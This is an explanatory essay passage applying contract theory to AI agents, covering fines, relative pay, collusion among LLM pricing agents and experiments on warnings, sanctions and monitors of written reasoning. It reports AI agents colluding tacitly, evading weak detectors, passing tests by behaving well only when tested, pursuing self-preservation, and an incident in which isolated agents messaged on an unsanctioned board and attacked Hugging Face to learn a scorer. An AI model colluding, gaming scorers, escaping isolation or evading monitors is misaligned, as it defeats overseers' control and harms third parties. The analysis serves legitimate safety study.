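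With diminishing returns, the principal can still earn a constant fraction of what she would earn if she knew in advance who was coming. She hires an agent if it adds enough to the team so far, and offers it twice the smallest share that would get it to work in that team. Later hires may reduce its contribution so much that it shirks, but by the doubling argument such free-riders account for at most half of the hired team's value. This guarantee requires agents to wait until hiring is over before deciding whether to work. If each had to decide on arrival, no hiring rule could guarantee a constant fraction, because the principal would have to ensure that later hires never left an earlier one with too little reason to work.

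Agents in this model also can't make side contracts. They reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

### Adding the coalition constraints

An algorithm can in principle take collusion into account. Once the principal has chosen a plan, each coalition constraint is a simple inequality in the payments, like an incentive constraint, so standard optimisation software can handle both. The two-agent contract that had to work whether or not the agents colluded was a small problem of this kind.

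Contracts that deter collusion are hard to compute because they must satisfy many constraints. If ten agents each choose whether to work, there are ten ways for a single agent to deviate but 1,023 ways for one or more to deviate, and each additional agent roughly doubles the larger number. Paying agents shares in a common project makes most of these checks unnecessary, because the individual incentive constraints already rule out joint shirking. The principal still has to check joint deviations if she uses relative pay or private instructions, or if agents can pass work to each other.

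## What pay, penalties and collusion mean for AI agents

An algorithm can compute a contract for AI agents, but the contract works only if its payments affect what they do. Contract theory assumes that agents value pay, can refuse a contract, can lose only what they have been paid or have posted as a bond, keep the same identity over time, and want compensation for joining a plan that leaves them worse off. These assumptions fit people and firms fairly well, but some of them fit AI agents badly. How well they fit depends on whether the principal is training a model or using a finished one.

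| Assumption | Model in training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A score that changes the model's parameters | Points, money or computing time that the prompt describes or the agent controls |
| Refusal | The model can't decline an update | The model can decline a task, but the operator can ask again or use another model |
| Limited liability | A score can be as low as the trainer likes | The agent can lose only the money, access or tasks it has |
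| Lasting identity | The parameters carry over between updates | Memory and accounts carry over only if the operator keeps them |
| Side payments | One agent's actions can raise another's score | Agents can trade information, computing time or favourable reviews |

### Incentives during and after training

In reinforcement learning, a training program scores what a model does and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works even if the model doesn't value the score or know about it. An incentive offered to a model after training doesn't change its parameters, so it works only if the model takes the offer into account and already pursues some goal that the offer would advance.

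Scores also cost the trainer no money, whether she gives 25 or 5. She can give −3.5 to an agent that has posted no deposit, so she doesn't have to leave it a rent. Relative and joint pay are attractive mostly because they save money, so she has less reason to accept the risk of collusion that comes with them. If she scores each agent on its own results, luck makes the scores noisier and learning slower, but the agents gain nothing by shirking together.

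Penalties during training can discourage only the collusion that the trainer can detect. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew, but the trainer could see every price. With an imperfect detector, an agent can raise its score either by competing or by colluding in a way the detector misses, and training may reinforce the undetected collusion.

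A trained model may not pursue a stated payoff very well. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, asked a small reasoning model from DeepSeek to set prices with no competitor. It earned 72 per cent of the most it could have when told to maximise profit, 88 per cent when told to maximise sales, and 24 per cent when told to maximise profit but with words such as "price" and "profit" replaced by letters. Price affected profit in the same way each time, so the wording made a large difference. A principal who offers such a model a bonus of 5 can't assume that it will respond as an agent who values the bonus at 5 would.

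### Refusal, liability and identity

A worker's ability to leave limits how badly a principal can treat them. A model in training can't leave, and a finished model that declines a task usually has no better offer, so the operator can impose fines that would drive a person away. Honest people would refuse a contract whose wrongful fines exceeded their rent, and the principal would learn from their refusal that the test for collusion was poor. AI agents may carry on under a bad test, which would deprive the operator of that warning.

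Once a model has been trained, an overseer can punish it only by taking away something it has. Besides score penalties, Idowu and colleagues suggest removing an agent's tools, memory or communication channels, or excluding it from valuable work temporarily or permanently. These sanctions deter an agent only if it needs what it would lose to achieve its goal, and an agent near the end of its task may need very little. But they can still prevent collusion by an agent that doesn't care about them. For example, an agent can't use a private channel to plan with others after losing access to it.

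An operator can present an altered agent as a new one, so future penalties also require a standard for how much a model must change before it counts as new. Idowu and colleagues point out that no accepted standard exists. A deposit from the operator avoids this problem, since the operator loses the deposit whatever it calls the model.

### Collusion without side payments

Agents that already care about each other's payoffs can collude without promising or paying compensation to anyone who loses. Under the relative bonus of 25, an agent whose peer works nets 1.0 whether it works or shirks, but shirking raises its peer's payoff from 1.0 to 5.0. The agent therefore shirks if it puts any positive weight on its peer's payoff.

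Copies of one model may also collude when each cares only about its own payoff, if they tend to choose alike. Suppose an agent believes its copy will make the same choice with probability m. It expects a payoff of m × 1 + (1 − m) × 5 from working and m × 3 + (1 − m) × 1 from shirking, so it prefers to shirk if m is above two-thirds. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. But two copies with the same habits could both shirk without reasoning about each other.

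Several of the principal's tools stop working when the parties share a goal. The table applies the earlier examples to parties who care about each other's payoffs as much as their own.

| Tool | Self-interested parties | Parties with a shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| Relative bonus of 25 | Both work if they meet once and can't make a side contract | At least one shirks |
| Making bribes lose 20% of their value | The monitor's reward can fall from 10 to 8 | The reward must stay at 10, because the monitor needs no bribe |
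| Secret wages for monitors | An average wage of 2.33 deters wrongdoing | The average wage must be 6 |
| Reward of 6 for informers, fine of 10 | One agent gains by reporting | The pair loses 4 by reporting |
| Using firms' ignorance of each other's values | The principal collects 9.7 for the road | She collects 8.2, because a firm will accept a small loss to help the other |

Rewarding informers doesn't deter collusion between agents that share a goal. The reward has to be smaller than the partner's fine, or the pair could profit by staging collusion and reporting it. The pair therefore always loses money by reporting. Replacing one agent doesn't help if the new one has the same goal, because their collusion never depended on trust or the threat of punishment.

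Individual bonuses still work when two agents share a goal, and under joint pay the shared goal can even help the principal. The agents would work for the joint bonus of 4.17 without the side contract that self-interested agents would need.

Agents may also share a goal unrelated to their pay, such as avoiding replacement. This gives them a stake in colluding that the principal didn't create and can't easily measure, and individual bonuses no longer remove it.

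### Rules in a prompt and fines that bite

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule against collusion with enforced sanctions. Two AI agents each ran a firm that sold the same two goods, and each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Each round, the agents chose how much of each good to sell. They could collude tacitly by dividing the market, each leaving one good to the other.

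One group of firms had no rules, a second had a prompt that forbade collusion, and a third had a simple program that checked for signs of market division. The program issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200, and in extreme cases suspended a firm for five rounds. Firms in the third group received a notice of their status each round and could return to good standing by competing. The researchers ran each condition 90 times with pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

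| | No rules | Rule in the prompt | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written rule had little effect on average, but its effect varied by model. Average severity fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Enforced sanctions reduced average severity for every pairing.

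The size of the fines is consistent with the earlier penalty formula, if the program never punishes honest firms. With the game's costs and demand, a firm earns about 1,444 a round by competing and 1,800 under a perfect division of the market, so it gains 356 by colluding. The lowest fine would cost the firm 630, which is enough to deter collusion if the program imposes it at least 56 per cent of the time when the firm colludes. The program would need to impose the highest fine only 20 per cent of the time.

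But the agents didn't behave like rational firms that foresaw the fines. A fine that fully deters collusion should rarely have to be imposed, yet the program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in all. The agents seem to have adjusted after they were caught. Because the program issued fines and notices together, the experiment can't show how much the notices contributed.

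The measure of collusion is also imperfect. The researchers judged its severity by how concentrated and specialised the market was, and the program punished the same things, so agents could have learned to avoid looking concentrated or specialised without competing harder. Profit fell by only 16 per cent, and the fines may account for part of that. Dividing the market also isn't always profitable. In the 2024 experiment that this one builds on, firms often settled on selling about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. At those quantities, each would earn about 1,438 a round, slightly less than by competing, and customers would pay lower prices than under competition.

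If copies collude because they think alike, an operator could mix models from different developers. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which this reduced collusion. It didn't help in the market-division experiment, where average severity without rules was 3.22 for mixed pairs and 2.98 for pairs of the same model. But each agent had to maximise its own firm's profit, so the experiment provides little evidence about copies with a shared goal.

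### Telling agents that someone is watching

Riemer and colleagues studied warnings and fines in a different game, in which two copies of the small DeepSeek model set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was about 1.93. The researchers measured collusion by profit gain, which is 0 if firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the joint maximum. They ran each version 20 times. Some prompts also included a warning that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts, or both.

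| Main instruction | No warning | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that warnings generally reduced collusion, but only slightly. Results varied so much between runs that none of the reductions can be clearly distinguished from chance. The only clear change was an increase in collusion, from 0.32 to 0.62, when agents given a hint to cooperate learned that someone was monitoring their thoughts. The researchers don't explain why. Since the warnings named no penalty, the penalty formula wouldn't predict much effect.

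Telling the agents to avoid collusion lowered profit gain from 0.44 to 0.19, apparently because the model became worse at setting prices. The average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, so customers paid more while the firms earned less. By contrast, GPT-5.4's profit gain fell from 0.20 with the basic instruction to 0.00 when the prompt forbade collusion, at an average price of 1.47. A written rule can therefore be enough to prevent collusion for some models in some games.

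The researchers also tried real deductions from profit, with another copy of the model acting as a "warden" that set the fines. The fines reduced profit gain only from 0.44 to 0.39. With three firms, profit gain was higher with the warden (0.31) than without (0.15), though the difference could be chance. The fines were too small to test fairly whether fines deter collusion. Colluding firms earned 27.4 a round instead of the competitive 22.3, so about 18 per cent of their profit came from colluding, but the warden took only about 4 per cent. Its prompt had told it to fine firms as little as possible. Larger fines may explain why sanctions worked better in the market-division experiment, but that experiment also used different models, a different game and a program with fixed rules in place of the warden.

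### Penalising what agents write

An operator might instead penalise agents whose written reasoning looks collusive. Riemer and colleagues tested how well this reasoning reflects behaviour by adjusting the model's activations as it wrote. They took the difference between activations from reasoning that had led to more collusion and activations from reasoning that had led to less, then added or subtracted it. Profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78 depending on the adjustment, but a model that read the reasoning always put the chance of collusion between 32 and 34 per cent. A panel of seven such judges did no better.

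Such a judge would be of little use in a contract. If it flagged 33.7 per cent of the most collusive agents and 32.4 per cent of the most competitive ones, the fine would have to be 1/(0.337 − 0.324), or about 77 times the gain from colluding. The judge's estimate rose to 42 per cent when agents had explicit instructions to collude, so, like some of the probes, it may have detected the instructions better than the behaviour. But the researchers had changed the agents' behaviour artificially, and collusion that arises in other ways may be easier to detect.

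Riemer and colleagues want regulators to certify AI agents by their behaviour before they make decisions in real markets. In contract terms, this checks an agent's hidden type before the principal signs the contract. The tests would be secret and change often. They would pair each agent with many kinds of partner and measure prices and profits. A certificate would lapse if the operator changed the prompt or the model. An agent that recognised a test could still pass by behaving well only during the test.

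Riemer and colleagues recommend assuming by default that reasoning agents will collude. Their own results give reason for caution about that advice, because one of the models they tested, GPT-5.4, stopped colluding when they told it to. This is a better reason than the objection critics may raise, that simple pricing games exaggerate the danger. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier.

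### Whether pay mattered in the Hugging Face attack

A much larger case of coordination happened outside these games. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were probably trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

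The closest thing to pay in this case was the score, and the agents' interest in the scorer suggests that the score mattered to them. If so, a larger reward for success would have given them more reason to attack. They would still have had a stake in their scores if each agent had been scored separately. Individual bonuses prevent collusion in the earlier examples because one agent can't improve another's results, but agents that can share information about a scorer can all benefit from it, and sharing takes almost no effort. Relative scoring would give a self-interested agent a reason to keep its discoveries to itself, but agents with a shared goal would pass them on anyway.

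A penalty for leaving the test environment might have deterred some agents, if they expected the operator to notice. But agents trying to understand the scorer may also learn how to avoid its penalties. Rewards for reporting are harder to judge. A race to report depends on agents behaving differently from one another, and about 500 agents didn't join the attack. But those agents may not have objected to it or even known about it.

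The operator had also expected isolation to prevent communication. Relative pay, secret instructions and payments for matching reports all become riskier if isolation fails. A principal who relies on it should therefore check how much she would lose under her contract if the agents could talk.

### Borrowing anti-collusion measures from people

In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues sorted the measures people use against collusion into five groups and proposed a counterpart for AI agents in each.

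| Human measure | Counterpart for AI agents | One of the open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower scores, loss of tools or exclusion | Tracing a joint outcome to a particular agent |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report, and agents whose only job is to find collusion | Checking reports, and getting them from agents that may not recognise what they do as collusion |
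| Monitoring and auditing | Logs of messages, actions and memory, with random audits | Distinguishing coordination from similarities due to shared training data |
| Market design | Simultaneous moves, delayed feedback, changing pseudonyms and a mix of models | Preventing collusion without blocking useful cooperation |
| Governance | Independent oversight, rotation, staged deployment and human power to shut agents down | Reviewing millions of interactions a day |

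Most of these counterparts are proposals that nobody has tested on language models at scale. How well some of them work would also depend on how the agents collude. Auctioneers use sealed bids, for example, because a cartel in an open auction can see a member cheat and punish it at once. Agents would likewise find it harder to enforce an agreement if they chose simultaneously and got delayed feedback. But copies that naturally choose alike have no agreement to enforce, so hiding their choices from each other may achieve nothing.

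Idowu and colleagues also warn that an overseer may struggle to distinguish harmful collusion from helpful cooperation. Contract theory offers a partial test, which is whether the principal gains or loses from the agreement. For example, agents under joint pay who punish each other for shirking are also making a side contract, but the principal gains from it. Penalizing all coordination would stop these helpful agreements as well as the harmful ones.

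The measures can interfere with one another. Restricting communication may prevent an agent from reporting a partner, and splitting information among agents can scatter the evidence an auditor needs. Giving agents pseudonyms that change makes it harder to retaliate against an informer, but it also makes it harder for agents on joint pay to hold a shirking colleague to account. Agents may also adapt to any fixed measure, for example by adding random variation to their behaviour or taking turns.

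### Whether models are economic agents

Rauba and colleagues defend the economic approach partly on practical grounds. People often aren't rational, but economists assume they are because it helps predict how incentives change behaviour. Rauba and colleagues expect this assumption to be at least as useful for models. They also argue that changing training rewards can't be the whole solution, because training hasn't stopped models from developing goals such as self-preservation. A principal can also restrict what agents can do, or attach rewards and penalties to what they choose. Rauba and colleagues suggest exploring tournaments, among other incentives, although tournaments are weak against joint shirking.

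Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional incentives will work on AI agents. An AI agent doesn't necessarily value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment may have no effect on it. A developer could make agents value their own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that contracts are supposed to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which bonuses can't fix. AI monitors bring the same risks as the agents they watch.

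The experiments support parts of both arguments. Fines changed the behaviour of agents with no wealth of their own, because the agents were trying to maximise a simulated profit, which the fines reduced. An operator can therefore use the goal she has assigned in place of self-interest. The small DeepSeek model responded to a ban on collusion by setting worse prices, which illustrates Kolt's point about competence. That objection should weaken as models improve, and GPT-5.4 already handled the same instruction well.

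An agent with a hidden goal is a harder case, and the one that most worries Rauba and colleagues. Fines that set back its assigned goal may not deter it. They might if it needs money, access or trust to pursue the hidden goal, but then it might stop behaving well once it has enough. The experiments on fines tested agents that pursued the goals in their prompts, so the results provide little evidence about this case.

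A principal can avoid some of these difficulties by contracting with the firm that supplies the agent. A firm values money, can refuse a bad contract and can post a deposit, and it can't change its identity as easily as a model can. One principle Kolt recommends is liability for the harm that agents cause, which also requires a person or firm that can pay. But if one firm supplies both the agent and its monitor, it pays the fines and collects the rewards for both. A reward for catching the agent then gives the firm a reason to report only if it exceeds what the firm loses when its agent is caught.
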